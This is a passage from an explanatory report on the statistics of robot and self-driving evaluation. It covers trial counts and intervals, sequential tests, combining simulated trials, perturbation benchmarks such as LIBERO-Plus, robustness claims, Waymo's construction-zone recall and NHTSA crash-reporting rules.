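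After someone reorganised the laboratory, the researchers retested policy A from four of the same starting arrangements. It failed all eight trials, although it had previously succeeded in 13 of 20 from those arrangements. If the reorganisation had made no difference, the chance of all eight failing would have been about 0.2%. The researchers could recognise the change because they had recorded the starting arrangements and could reproduce them. If they had used new arrangements, they might have attributed the failures to a harder set of shirts.

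Resets can cause the same problem more gradually. If the operator lays the shirt out a little more neatly each time, later trials become easier, and a policy tested in the afternoon has an advantage over one tested in the morning. Sunlight moving across the table could have the opposite effect.

### What ten or twenty trials can show

Even a carefully run test leaves a robot's success rate very uncertain if it has few trials. After 20 successes in 20 trials, the exact two-sided 95% interval for the success rate runs from 83.2% to 100%, so the robot could still fail one time in six. After 10 successes in 10 trials, the lower end is 69.2%.

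Estimates are even less precise for success rates near the middle of the range. In *RoboLab*, which presents a simulated test suite for robot arms, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) calculate that ten trials leave an uncertainty of about ±30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50% and ±19 points when it is near 90%. They use the bell-curve formula, which gives an interval extending past 100% when the success rate is 90%. The exact interval for 9 successes in 10 trials is 55.5% to 99.7%.

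Comparing two policies takes more trials, because both success rates are uncertain. The table shows how many trials each policy needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, using a standard two-sided test at the 5% level.

| True success rates | Trials needed per policy |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 93 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 90% and 95% | 435 |
| 95% and 99% | 285 |

When two policies are tested in 20 trials each, one that succeeds 60% of the time will outscore one that succeeds 70% of the time in about one comparison in five. Yang and colleagues recommend at least 100 trials per task to detect differences smaller than 10 points. One hundred trials are enough to estimate one success rate to within about 10 points, but they give only a 32% chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 70%.

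Starting both policies from the same positions can reduce the number of trials needed. Only the pairs in which one policy succeeds and the other fails are then informative. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference if the policies' results differ in 30% of pairs. If they differ in 50% of pairs, the same formula gives 96 pairs, which is no improvement on the 93 trials per policy needed without pairing. Abuelsamen acknowledges that the literature doesn't report how often two policies' results differ, so a laboratory would need a pilot test to know how many pairs to plan for.

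### Recommendations and practice since 2024

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the behaviour's designer write a detailed success criterion in advance and that someone else judge the trials, which makes any ambiguity in the criterion more likely to be noticed. The person who gives the demonstrations should not be the evaluator either, and the same people should evaluate every policy. To reproduce the starting positions, testers can mark the table or overlay a saved photograph on the live camera image. They should alternate between policies within one session, without telling the evaluator which policy is running.

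They also recommend recording which steps of the task the robot completes. In a test of three pancake-turning policies, the overall success rates were 83% (15 of 18), 65% (11 of 17) and 17% (4 of 23). The third policy picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23 trials, but lifted the pancake in only 5. Developers can see from this that lifting causes most of the failures. The policy still fails at the whole task 83% of the time, so a report needs both the step results and the overall failure rate.

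These recommendations are sensible, but they don't specify how many trials to run. Abuelsamen criticizes this omission and notes that in the 2024 paper's own example, with about 20 trials per policy, an 18-point difference leaves more than a 10% chance that the apparently worse policy is the better one. A team at the Toyota Research Institute, where most of the 2024 paper's researchers work, later adopted a fixed 50 real trials for each task, policy and condition. The team also warned that many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

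Abuelsamen's survey covers only papers on multi-fingered hands. Of its 113 papers, 89 report experiments on a real robot, and 19 of those give no trial count. Another 39 give a number for each task or condition. The most common number is 10, and the median is 15. Reporting has changed little over time. About two-thirds of the papers from 2025 onwards state a trial count, compared with three-fifths of earlier ones, and the counts have not grown since 2024. The survey's figures for good reporting are minimums, because it does not distinguish numbers that Abuelsamen missed from numbers that papers left out.

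The time trials take explains part of this. Comparing two policies on three tasks with 57 pairs each takes 342 trials, or nearly six hours at one trial a minute, not counting repairs or scoring. Abuelsamen proposes 100 real trials per task and condition to estimate a single success rate to within 10 percentage points. Nobody has yet run the full proposed protocol.

### RoboArena, The Colosseum and AutoEval

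Several projects have tried to make larger tests practical. *RoboArena* (2025) distributes the work among laboratories, where evaluators compare two policies at a time on the same task. To check the resulting ranking of seven policies, evaluators also ran all seven on every task and scored their progress. The developers compared the method with a conventional test of 17 tasks and 44 trials per policy. Even if all 44 trials were independent, a success rate near 50% in that test would have an uncertainty of about ±15 points.

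Abuelsamen criticises *RoboArena* for reporting neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy, despite collecting thousands of trials at seven institutions. The data are still useful despite this reporting fault, because they are public and other researchers can calculate the missing intervals. A later analysis used up to 641 trials for each of four policies.

A ranking also leaves out how often the policies fail. Yang and colleagues found that four policies ranked in the same order in their simulated suite as in *RoboArena*, which rates policies with chess-style Elo scores. Two random orderings of four policies match one time in 24, so this is only modest evidence that the simulator predicts real rankings. The top policy in both, π0.5, failed 72% of the simulated trials, which its Elo score does not show.

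The Colosseum tests policies in simulated scenes altered in various ways. Abuelsamen objects that it used only one training seed and one evaluation seed per policy and gave no intervals for its simulated results. A seed fixes the random choices in a program, so training with a different seed produces a different policy. The objection is serious because these policies can differ greatly, as they did for the driving model TransFuser++. A thousand trials of one trained policy would measure that policy precisely but would not show whether the training method usually produces policies that perform as well.

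AutoEval replaces the operator with software that resets the scene and judges each trial. Abuelsamen objects that its developers describe ±10% as the natural variance of robot evaluations without giving the formula behind their intervals. A single figure cannot suit every result because the margin varies with the success rate. With 50 trials, the bell-curve formula gives ±14 points at 50% success and ±7 points at 94%.

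Automatic judging adds its own errors. If a policy fails in 1% of trials and the software wrongly marks 3% of successes as failures, the reported failure rate will be about 4%, and running more trials will not correct it. A report from an automated station should therefore include a comparison of the software's judgments with a person's.

### Stopping a comparison early

A tester who sees one policy far ahead after 15 trials will want to stop. Stopping early because of the results makes false findings more likely under an ordinary statistical test, as it did for the fleet operator who kept checking its crash record. Suppose two policies are equally good, and the tester runs a two-sided test at the 5% level after each equal batch of trials, stopping as soon as it shows a difference. The tester will wrongly find a difference in about 14% of comparisons with up to five batches, and in about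 19% with up to ten.

A sequential test allows for these checks in advance. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe one called N-SCORE, which asks whether a new policy is better than an old one. It keeps a running measure of evidence, *X*, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the tester multiplies it as follows:

new *X* = old *X* × [1 + *ξ* × (score of new policy − score of old policy)]

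The scores and the weight *ξ* lie between 0 and 1, and the method sets *ξ* from earlier trials only. The tester declares the new policy better if *X* reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the permitted rate of false findings. For a rate of 5%, the threshold is 20.

Suppose *ξ* stays at 0.5 and each trial scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. If only the new policy succeeds, *X* grows by half. If only the old one succeeds, *X* halves. If both succeed or both fail, *X* doesn't change. Eight wins for the new policy without a loss take *X* to 25.6, which is enough to stop. With one loss, the new policy needs ten wins.

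If the new policy is no better, *X* does not grow on average, whatever weights the method chooses. Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory, then implies that the chance of *X* ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. This limit covers the whole sequence of trials, so the tester can check *X* after every pair.

Snyder and colleagues state their theorem as a limit on the chance that a declared improvement is false, but their proof limits the chance of declaring an improvement when there is none. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 changes, of which 10 are real improvements, and detects 8 of those. If it also wrongly declares 5% of the other 90 to be improvements, or about 4.5, more than a third of its declared improvements will be false.

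The researchers measured the savings by replaying trials from the Toyota Research Institute's study, which compared two policies on five real-robot tasks with 50 trials per policy. They also applied STEP, a 2025 sequential test that works only with success-or-failure results. For N-SCORE, they used partial credit for completed steps.

| Real-robot task | Trials per policy, success or failure (STEP) | Trials per policy, partial credit (N-SCORE) |
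|---|---|---|
| Bike rotor | No decision after 50 | No decision after 50 |
| Cutting an apple | No decision after 50 | 29 |
| Cleaning litter | No decision after 50 | 36 |
| Clearing a counter | 23 | 16 |
| Setting up breakfast | 15 | 12 |
| Total for both policies | 376 of 500 | 286 of 500 |

STEP saved 25% of the trials and N-SCORE saved 43%. An older sequential method, also using partial credit, needed only 260 trials. N-SCORE did better on the *RoboArena* data, where it separated four policies with 1,419 trials. The older method used 1,881 and still could not separate two of them. The percentage savings depend on the planned maximum of 50, which Snyder and colleagues describe as arbitrary. With a larger maximum, the easy comparisons would show greater savings.

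Much of N-SCORE's advantage comes from measuring partial credit rather than task completion. A policy can complete more steps on average and still finish the task less often. The third pancake policy, for example, did very well until the step of removing the pancake from the pan. Partial credit is useful for choosing between designs, but a claim about the residual failure rate must be based on complete successes and failures.

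Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the estimated difference in success rates. If a comparison ends after 12 trials because one policy is far ahead, that policy has probably had a lucky run. Abuelsamen therefore recommends that a test that stops early report a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals that remains valid at every stopping point. The sequential tests also assume that conditions stay the same from one trial to the next, so their guarantees would not hold if someone rearranged the laboratory halfway through.

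### Adding simulated trials

Simulated trials cost little to run, but pooling them with real ones can give a badly wrong estimate of the real success rate. According to Abuelsamen, AutoEval's developers found a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 real ones on the same task. If a tester added 10,000 simulated trials with the same 12% success rate to the 50 real ones, the pooled rate would also be about 12%, with a very narrow interval, even though the policy succeeded in 94% of the real trials.

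Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use the real trials to correct the simulator. They reproduce each real trial in simulation and measure the difference between the two scores. They also run many more simulated trials without real counterparts. In its simplest form, the estimate is

real success rate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

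In the AutoEval example, the simulated average is 12% and the average difference is 82 points, which gives the correct 94%. The simulator's bias cancels out. What matters for precision is whether the simulator's errors are consistent. With *n* pairs and *N* additional simulated trials, the variance of the estimate is

variance of (real − simulated)/*n* + variance of simulated scores/*N*

More simulation shrinks only the second term. Even with unlimited simulation, the method is more precise than using the real trials alone only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores vary equally, this requires a correlation between them above 0.5. Using a simulator that predicts individual results only slightly better than chance therefore gives a less precise estimate than using the real trials alone.

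Badithela and colleagues tested this with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They measured how well one policy, trained only to put a tomato on a plate, handled the other objects. They used 60 objects for paired real and simulated tests, and up to 700 others in simulation only. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and adding the simulations narrowed the average 90% interval from 18.7 to 16 points. Matching that precision with real trials alone would have required about a third more of them.

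They repeated the test with π0, a general-purpose policy that they had trained further on seven objects. With four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved about 20% of the real trials. When they left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05, and none of their combined methods beat the real trials alone. The other three positions were easy for the robot, and the simulator could not predict the small differences between them. The simulator and the policy were the same in both tests, so a good correlation in one test does not justify using a simulator in the next.

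Calculating both intervals and publishing the narrower one would break the confidence guarantee. Badithela and colleagues offer a version that accounts for this choice by dividing the permitted error between the two intervals, with three-quarters for the combined interval and a quarter for the one from the real trials alone.

The guarantee also requires the simulated objects to come from the same population as the real ones. In these experiments, the additional objects came from online collections of 3D models, and the researchers removed models unlike anything in the real set. This is a reasonable approximation, but if the remaining models were easier to grasp than real kitchen items, the interval could be wrong, and readers could not tell from its width.

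### Continuous operation

Nearly all of these tests reset the scene after every trial, but a factory robot has to start each job with the scene as its last job left it. Holiday Robotics' *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of seven simulated factory tasks, therefore lets the robot continue without resets. The company has checked the scoring with scripted movements but has not yet compared any policies.

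Small failure rates add up quickly over repeated jobs. If jobs are independent, a robot that succeeds in 95% of them completes 20 in a row only 36% of the time, as Holiday Robotics calculates. At 99%, it does so 82% of the time. But jobs often aren't independent, because a dropped part can block the next job.

Dependence between failures changes what a failure rate means and how precise it is. Suppose two robots each work through ten runs of 100 jobs and fail 50 of the 1,000 jobs. The first robot's failures are scattered, and it recovers from each one. The second drops a part halfway through one run and fails every remaining job in that run. Both have a failure rate of 5%, but the second had one fault, which a person could have fixed in a minute.

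Treating the 1,000 jobs as independent gives an uncertainty of about ±1.4 points. If results within a run have a correlation of 0.1, the jobs provide only as much information as 92 independent ones, and the uncertainty is about ±4.5 points. Holiday Robotics therefore treats each run as the unit of statistical analysis. For the second robot, even ten runs provide little information about how often such a blockage happens, because it happened only once.

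Trials also need a rule for counting unfinished jobs. If a robot completes 90 jobs, fails 4 and is still working on 6 when the run ends, its success rate is 96% of finished jobs or 90% of all jobs. A robot that gets stuck on difficult jobs without giving up will look better by the first measure. Holiday Robotics similarly warns against reporting only the average time of completed jobs, because this favours robots that complete only the easy ones.

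Failures per hour and failures per job can rank robots differently. A robot that does 30 jobs an hour and fails in 2% of them fails 0.6 times an hour. One that does 300 jobs an hour and fails in 1% of them fails 3 times an hour, although it is more reliable on each job. The faster speed is realistic, since Holiday Robotics cites a bin-picking system, Dex-Net 4.0, that averaged more than 300 picks an hour. At 300 picks an hour, even a failure rate of one in 1,000 means a failure about every three hours.

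For a factory, the number of times a person has to help may matter more than either rate. In AutoEval, for example, a robot arm completed about 850 trials in 24 hours, with regular pauses for cooling and three human interventions, according to Abuelsamen. That is one intervention every 8 hours, but with only three events, the exact 95% interval runs from one every 2.7 hours to one every 39 hours. The figure measures how well the test station kept running, not how often the policy failed, because the station is built to reset the scene and continue after a failed trial.

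A low intervention rate does not always mean that a robot performed well. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, that withholding necessary help can make a robot less safe or prevent it from completing its task. If an operator watches a robot crush a box and does not step in, the intervention count stays at zero. Trials therefore need a written rule for when to intervene, and the report should list failures and unsafe contacts beside the intervention count. It should also give the time that people spent helping, because three one-minute interventions require much less help than three one-hour interventions.

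Under the zero-failure bound, a tester must run a robot for 24 hours without an intervention to show with 95% confidence that it needs help less than once per eight-hour shift. Showing that it needs help less than once a week in round-the-clock operation takes three weeks without an intervention. Both figures assume a constant intervention rate, so a short test could miss problems that develop slowly, such as a gripper pad that wears smooth after a month.

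## Tests under changed conditions and the reach of a robustness claim

Testers can measure a failure rate precisely by keeping laboratory conditions constant, but the rate may not hold if someone moves the camera or uses different cups. They therefore change the conditions deliberately. If the system still works, its developer usually calls it robust, but that word can refer to claims that need very different evidence.

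### Four claims called robust

Suppose that a developer has a robot arm that picks up mugs, and calls it robust. The developer could mean any of these:

- Listed conditions: the arm picked up these 12 mugs under these three lamps.
- Population average: over all the mugs in a city's cafés, the arm succeeds 95% of the time.
- Worst case: the arm succeeds at least 90% of the time with every mug between 6 and 10 cm wide, including the most awkward one.
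- New kind of condition: the arm will also cope with wet mugs, although nobody has tried one.

To support the claim about listed conditions, the developer needs enough runs of each combination of mug and lamp. It takes 59 runs without a failure to bring the upper bound on the failure rate for one combination down to 5%, so testing all 36 combinations takes about 2,100 runs. The results would not support a conclusion about any mug outside the twelve tested.

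Estimating a population average requires a random sample. The developer has to define which cafés count and then draw mugs from them at random, because someone who picks a dozen by hand may favor those with large handles. Even a correct average can hide a condition in which the arm always fails. If the arm drops one type of mug every time and never drops any other, and that type makes up 5% of the population, its success rate is 95%, but it will fail every time in a café that owns only that type.

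To establish a worst-case claim, the developer can test every mug if the set is small. A range of widths contains infinitely many values, so tests at 6, 8 and 10 cm also need a reason why performance can't collapse at 7 cm. The geometry of the gripper may provide one. Otherwise, the developer can search for a mug on which the arm succeeds less than 90% of the time, but if the search finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on how the search was done and how extensive it was. Once established, a worst-case claim is strong because it guarantees an average success rate of at least 90% for any mix of mugs in the set.

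All of these tests used dry mugs, so the results would have been the same whether the arm grips wet mugs well or drops them every time. Testing more dry mugs would not help, and the developer needs either to test the arm with wet mugs or to have a good reason to think that water makes no difference.

### Perturbation suites for robot arms

A perturbation suite takes tasks that a system already does well and changes one factor at a time, such as the lighting. In The Colosseum, an early suite from 2024, single changes cut the success rate by a third to a half, according to Abuelsamen, and all the changes together cut it by more than three quarters.

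Several newer test suites alter LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for robot arms. Many vision-language-action models (policies that take written instructions) succeed on more than 90% of LIBERO runs. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks repeat the training tasks, with only imperceptible changes in the objects' positions. A model can therefore score well by repeating memorised movements.

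*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generated 14,000 variants of the 40 tasks, with 2,000 for each of seven factors, and tested ten models on them. The table shows how many percentage points the models' success rates fell.

| Changed factor | Average drop | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 62 | 19 | 91 |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 45 | 88 |
| Blur and other image noise | 40 | 10 | 70 |
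| Object layout | 30 | 15 | 61 |
| Lighting | 30 | 6 | 72 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 14 | 50 |
| Background | 23 | 3 | 65 |

Changes to the camera and the starting pose caused the largest drops, but this ranking depends on how far the researchers changed each factor. For example, they moved the camera to as much as twice its original distance. If they had moved it by only a few centimetres and dimmed the lights almost to darkness, lighting could easily have caused the largest drop. The averages also weight one design heavily, since five of the ten models are versions of OpenVLA or build on it.

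A single factor can mix harmless changes with very harmful ones. Fei and colleagues split object layout into two parts and found that five of the models lost little success when there were extra objects on the table, but much more when the target object had moved. Zhou and colleagues ran each task 50 times and found the same weakness in a more extreme form. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, while a newer model, π0.5, still had some success up to about 0.4 units. In one case the researchers removed the object, and the robot still made the grasping motion.

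A successor, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), adds faults inside the robot, such as late commands and wrong readings of the arm's position. It tested seven models on the same 40 tasks, applying 22 changes at three strengths, with five runs of each. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of runs without the changes, but their averages fell to between 40% and 63% when the changes were applied. Blocking part of the camera's view reduced success the most, to an average of 33% of its original level. Errors in the reported position of the robot's hand reduced it to 39%, and delayed commands to 48%. Extra objects had the least effect, reducing it to 78%.

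Individual models differed widely from the averages. When the instruction also contained distracting text, two models failed almost every time, even at the mildest strength, while the other five kept 60% to 73% of their original success. The strength of a change can matter as much as the choice of model. With motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, kept 61% of its original success at the mild setting, 29% at the medium one and 2% at the strong one. A developer who had tested only mild blur would not have known how far performance falls under stronger blur.

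Chen and colleagues' overall score is an average over the 22 changes they chose. Ten of these affect the camera image and only two affect the surroundings, so a robot in a factory where the cameras are good but careless workers disturb the surroundings would face a very different mix of changes. Scores from different test suites are also hard to compare. One model, UniVLA, succeeded in 95% of unaltered runs in Fei and colleagues' tests but 79% in Chen and colleagues'.

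A newer model does better on the two weakest factors. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) tested it on all seven LIBERO-Plus factors and reports success in 70% of tasks with a moved camera and 66% with a changed starting pose. The best of Fei and colleagues' ten models succeeded in 65% and 46%.

Fei and colleagues also retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 examples that covered every factor except the robot's starting pose. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 56% to 93%, although the training views were only 5° away from the test views. With a changed starting pose, it rose only from 22% to 30%, so most of the improvement on a change the model had trained on did not carry over to one it hadn't. This is one experiment, and starting poses may simply be harder to learn, but it shows why success with six kinds of change is weak evidence of success with a seventh.

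### Why conditions count for more than runs

Suppose a tester picks ten of the city's cafés at random and the arm works in all of them. The zero-failure bound, applied to cafés instead of runs, still allows failure in up to 26% of the city's cafés.

Running the arm 1,000 times in each café instead of 20 would not lower this bound, because the tester would only learn more about the same ten cafés. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 cafés. The tester has to define a failing café in advance, perhaps as one where the arm succeeds less than 90% of the time, and needs enough runs in each café to tell whether it is failing.

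The same problem affects an average success rate. Like a factory robot's jobs within one run, trials with the same object tend to turn out alike, because some objects are easy to grip and others are hard. If *ρ* is the correlation between two trials with the same object, and each object has *m* trials, then

equivalent number of independent trials = total trials / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0, the choice of object makes no difference and every trial counts as an independent one. If the correlation is 1, trials with the same object either all succeed or all fail, so twenty of them provide no more information than one. The table shows three ways to allocate 200 trials when the correlation is 0.3.

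| Objects | Trials per object | Equivalent independent trials | Uncertainty at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 30 | ±18 points |
| 40 | 5 | 91 | ±10 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±7 points |

If the correlation between trials on the same object is 0.3, even an unlimited number of trials on ten objects would provide only as much information as 33 independent trials (10/0.3). Among the papers on robot hands in Abuelsamen's survey that state how many unseen objects they used, half used ten or fewer. Abuelsamen recommends about 93 objects for a claim accurate to within 10 percentage points. That figure is cautious because it treats each object as a single success or failure, and 40 objects would be enough if the correlation is 0.3. But a laboratory does not know the correlation until it has tested a fair number of objects several times each.

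The number of conditions a benchmark samples depends on the claim. LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 tasks after Fei and colleagues removed those that all or most models could solve, but they are all variants of the same 40 tasks. The 10,030 variants are a large sample for a claim about how models handle altered versions of those tasks. For a claim about household tasks in general, the sample is the 40 original tasks, which were not chosen at random. For a claim about kinds of disturbance, the sample is seven. Even if those seven were drawn at random from all possible kinds and a model passed every one, up to 35% of kinds could still make it fail.

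*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares a new design, JAM, with a baseline on 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks, run once each. When the camera was moved, JAM completed 71 tasks that the baseline failed, and the baseline completed 9 that JAM failed. With a different underlying model, these numbers were 31 and 28, a difference that chance could easily explain. One run per task doesn't show which tasks a model reliably fails, but it estimates the average success rate far better than 100 runs on each of 15 tasks.

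The number of trials still matters when testing whether one particular change does any harm. Abuelsamen gives the example of a policy whose success rate falls from 50% to 30% when the tester alters one factor. With 40 trials in each condition, the ratio of the two rates is 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 1.06, so the tester can't rule out that the change had no effect. Reliably detecting a drop of that size takes about 101 trials in each condition.

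### Combinations of conditions

Conditions rarely change one at a time. Rain makes a road wet, darkens the sky and puts drops on the camera. Testing eight factors at four levels each gives 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. Running each once on a real robot, at one minute per trial, would take more than 45 days without a break.

Pairwise coverage is a common compromise. The tester chooses a set of tests in which every level of every factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor. Eight factors with four levels each form 28 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, for a total of 448. Each test covers 28 of these combinations, and a standard design covers each of the 448 twice in 32 tests.

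These 32 tests will reveal any failure that always occurs with a particular setting or pair of settings. They can miss a failure that needs three settings at once, because 32 tests can include at most half of the 3,584 possible three-setting combinations. They can also miss a failure that happens only sometimes. If a certain pair of settings makes the robot fail 30% of the time, the robot will pass both tests of that pair 49% of the time. Passing all 32 tests does not give a failure rate for everyday use, because the tests include rare pairs as often as common ones.

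Testers might hope to work out the effect of a combination from the effects of its parts, but Fei and colleagues found that this was too optimistic. They tested OpenVLA-OFT on six factors, separately and in all 15 pairs, with 2,000 runs of each. It succeeded 86% of the time with a changed background and 57% with a moved camera. If the two effects were independent, then starting from its unaltered success rate of 97%, we would expect

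97% × (86/97) × (57/97) ≈ 51%

The model actually succeeded 38% of the time. All 15 pairs of changes had success rates below those expected from independent effects, and the researchers' test found a statistically significant interaction in 12 of them. Success was lowest, at 19%, when the camera was moved and the starting pose changed. The 11-point loss from changing only the background was not enough to predict how much a new background matters once the camera has moved.

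Combining several changes in test conditions can also change which system looks best. Abuelsamen describes Bench2Dex, a test suite for two-handed robots. The best model under ordinary conditions succeeded about half the time. When several conditions changed at once, it succeeded about a fifth of the time and was no longer the best.

### Waymo's construction-zone recall

A driving system can have a low crash rate overall and still fail badly in one condition. In June 2026, Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 robotaxis because they could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Waymo reported the details to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

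Waymo lists 13 events. In six of them, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn about closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to Waymo, the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

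The report mentions no collision in any of these events, so they would not appear in a crash rate. Even if some had ended in crashes, the rate might hardly have moved. If a fleet met an unexpected freeway closure once every 500,000 miles, drove into half of them, and crashed in one of every 50 it entered, this would add 0.02 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes in the insurers' study was 1.28 per million miles, so the increase would be hard to notice even though the cars in this example fail at half of the closures.

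The probability of failure at a closure is unknown, because the report does not give the number of closures that Waymo's cars handled correctly. The 13 events are probably not independent. Twelve happened on two days, which suggests that several cars made the same mistake at the same few closures. The events in May also show the limits of a fix, because a month after Waymo responded to cars that ignored ramp signs, other cars failed in a different city at closures marked with cones.

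In the version NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo described the remedy only in general terms. The July version lists the changes. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows down when the car may be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June. Neither version includes test results. To support a claim that the cars now handle closures, Waymo would need results from a random sample of closures in many places, marked in different ways, by day and by night.

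A month earlier, Waymo had narrowed its service to deal with another specific condition. On faster roads, its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane that they could not cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Geo.tv's *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that an empty robotaxi had driven into such a lane in San Antonio. NHTSA confirmed that Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. Waymo was right to restrict its service first, because a company can keep its cars away from floods before it can show that they handle them.

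### When a claim may go beyond the tests

Someone could object that if a result holds only for the exact conditions tested, the test is uninformative. No future condition will exactly repeat a tested one, because the light will be slightly different and the gripper slightly more worn. The result would then never apply to the conditions customers care about.

Every useful claim extrapolates, but some extrapolations have much better support than others. A developer can fairly make one by stating the reason for it, as long as the reason leads to testable predictions. Fei and colleagues' work contains one reason that passed such a test and one that failed.

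Lighting changes lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by only 11 points. The researchers attributed this to the model's second camera, on the robot's wrist, which sees the object from close up, where lighting matters less. Two results support this explanation. Three models still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time with the main camera blacked out, but almost never with both cameras blacked out. The version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera lost 27 points under the lighting changes. It is therefore reasonable to expect a robot with a wrist camera to tolerate some untested kinds of lighting, though not a lamp that shines straight into that camera.

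Rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by only 16 points, largely because the model ignored the wording. On a group of object-picking tasks, it did about as well with no instruction at all. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, the models tested usually picked up the original one, and success fell almost to zero. The 16-point drop is therefore not evidence that the model understands language, and it would have been a very poor predictor of how the model handles new instructions.

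The drops of 11 and 16 points look much the same in a results table, so a developer who wants to extrapolate from a small drop has to find out why it was small.

### Rewriting a claim

Suppose that a company writes, "Our robot uses OpenVLA-OFT, which is robust to lighting." Fei and colleagues' results support something narrower:

In the LIBERO simulator, OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera succeeded in 97% of runs with the original lighting and 86% with altered lighting. The tests used variants of 40 tasks that the model had trained on, changing the colour and direction of the light, the highlights and the shadows. In a separate experiment, the success rate was 82% with altered lighting alone and 40% when the camera moved as well.

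The new version is longer and less impressive, but a customer can use it. A customer who plans to bolt the camera to a wall can worry less about the 40%, and one whose camera gets knocked every week knows to ask for more tests. The company could add that the wrist camera explains part of the tolerance, because the researchers tested that explanation.

The claim still does not cover real kitchens. To include them, the company could run five trials in each of 40 randomly chosen customer kitchens. If results from the same kitchen have a correlation of 0.3, the company could estimate the average success rate to within about 10 percentage points. It would also learn whether the robot fails every trial in some kitchens.

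## Crash records from public roads

A fleet on public roads meets the conditions on its routes as often as they really occur. Its crash record is therefore the most direct evidence of its residual failure rate, provided researchers also know how far it drove and how often human drivers crash on the same streets. In the United States, most of the public record comes from a rule that NHTSA, the federal regulator, wrote to find vehicle defects. The rule produces crash counts, which researchers have to convert into rates themselves.

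### The Standing General Order

In 2021, NHTSA began requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and the more advanced kinds of driver assistance. The current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers crashes on public roads in which the automation was on during the impact or at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The order defines a crash as any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, injury or damage. A company must report a crash even if its own vehicle touched nothing, as long as someone alleges that the vehicle contributed to it.

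Companies have five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. The same deadline applies to ADS crashes in which a vehicle needs a tow. Less serious ADS crashes go into monthly reports. A company that fails to report can be penalized up to $27,874 per violation per day, so it has good reason to report even scratches that a private driver would ignore.

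Before the 2025 amendment, ADS companies had to report property damage of any amount. Now they have to report damage of up to $1,000 only if their vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. If another driver tapped a stationary robotaxi and did $400 of damage, the operator had to report the crash in May 2025 but not in July 2025. An analyst who compares counts from before and after the change could therefore mistake the effect of the new rule for better driving.

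The order does not require companies to report mileage. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA's notice about extending the order, describes it as an early-warning mechanism not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons of technologies. NHTSA argues that collecting mileage would change the order's focus and give companies more work, and that it can request mileage when it investigates a particular fault. This is reasonable for a regulator looking for defects, since one well-described crash can reveal a fault. But NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable ADS crashes a year, and without mileage nobody outside the companies can tell whether a rising number reflects worse driving or more cars. Monthly mileage totals for each company and city would be enough to calculate a basic crash rate, and reporting them would probably take much less work than the crash reports.

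Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the automation version, whether the vehicle was within its ODD, and the narrative of the crash. An outsider needs the first two to establish the scope of a claim, and the narrative to find out what happened. The type of system can also be recorded incorrectly. NHTSA warns that under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes reported driver assistance as an ADS, or the reverse.

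### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues, a July 2026 preprint, shows how much work it takes to get a crash rate from these reports. The study began with every report on a highly automated vehicle from July 2021 to December 2024.

| What remained after each step | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports in the federal file | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation engaged | 736 |
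| Police-reportable crashes, all companies | 159 |
| Police-reportable crashes, Waymo | 89 |
| Police-reportable crashes, Waymo with no human driver | 64 |

The researchers first removed duplicate reports. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise, for example, had both reported every Cruise crash. The researchers then removed 239 incidents in which the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road, or nothing they considered a crash had happened, such as when a parking gate came down on a car. Two more incidents lacked a usable narrative. Axios's figure of roughly a quarter covers only this step, for all the companies together.

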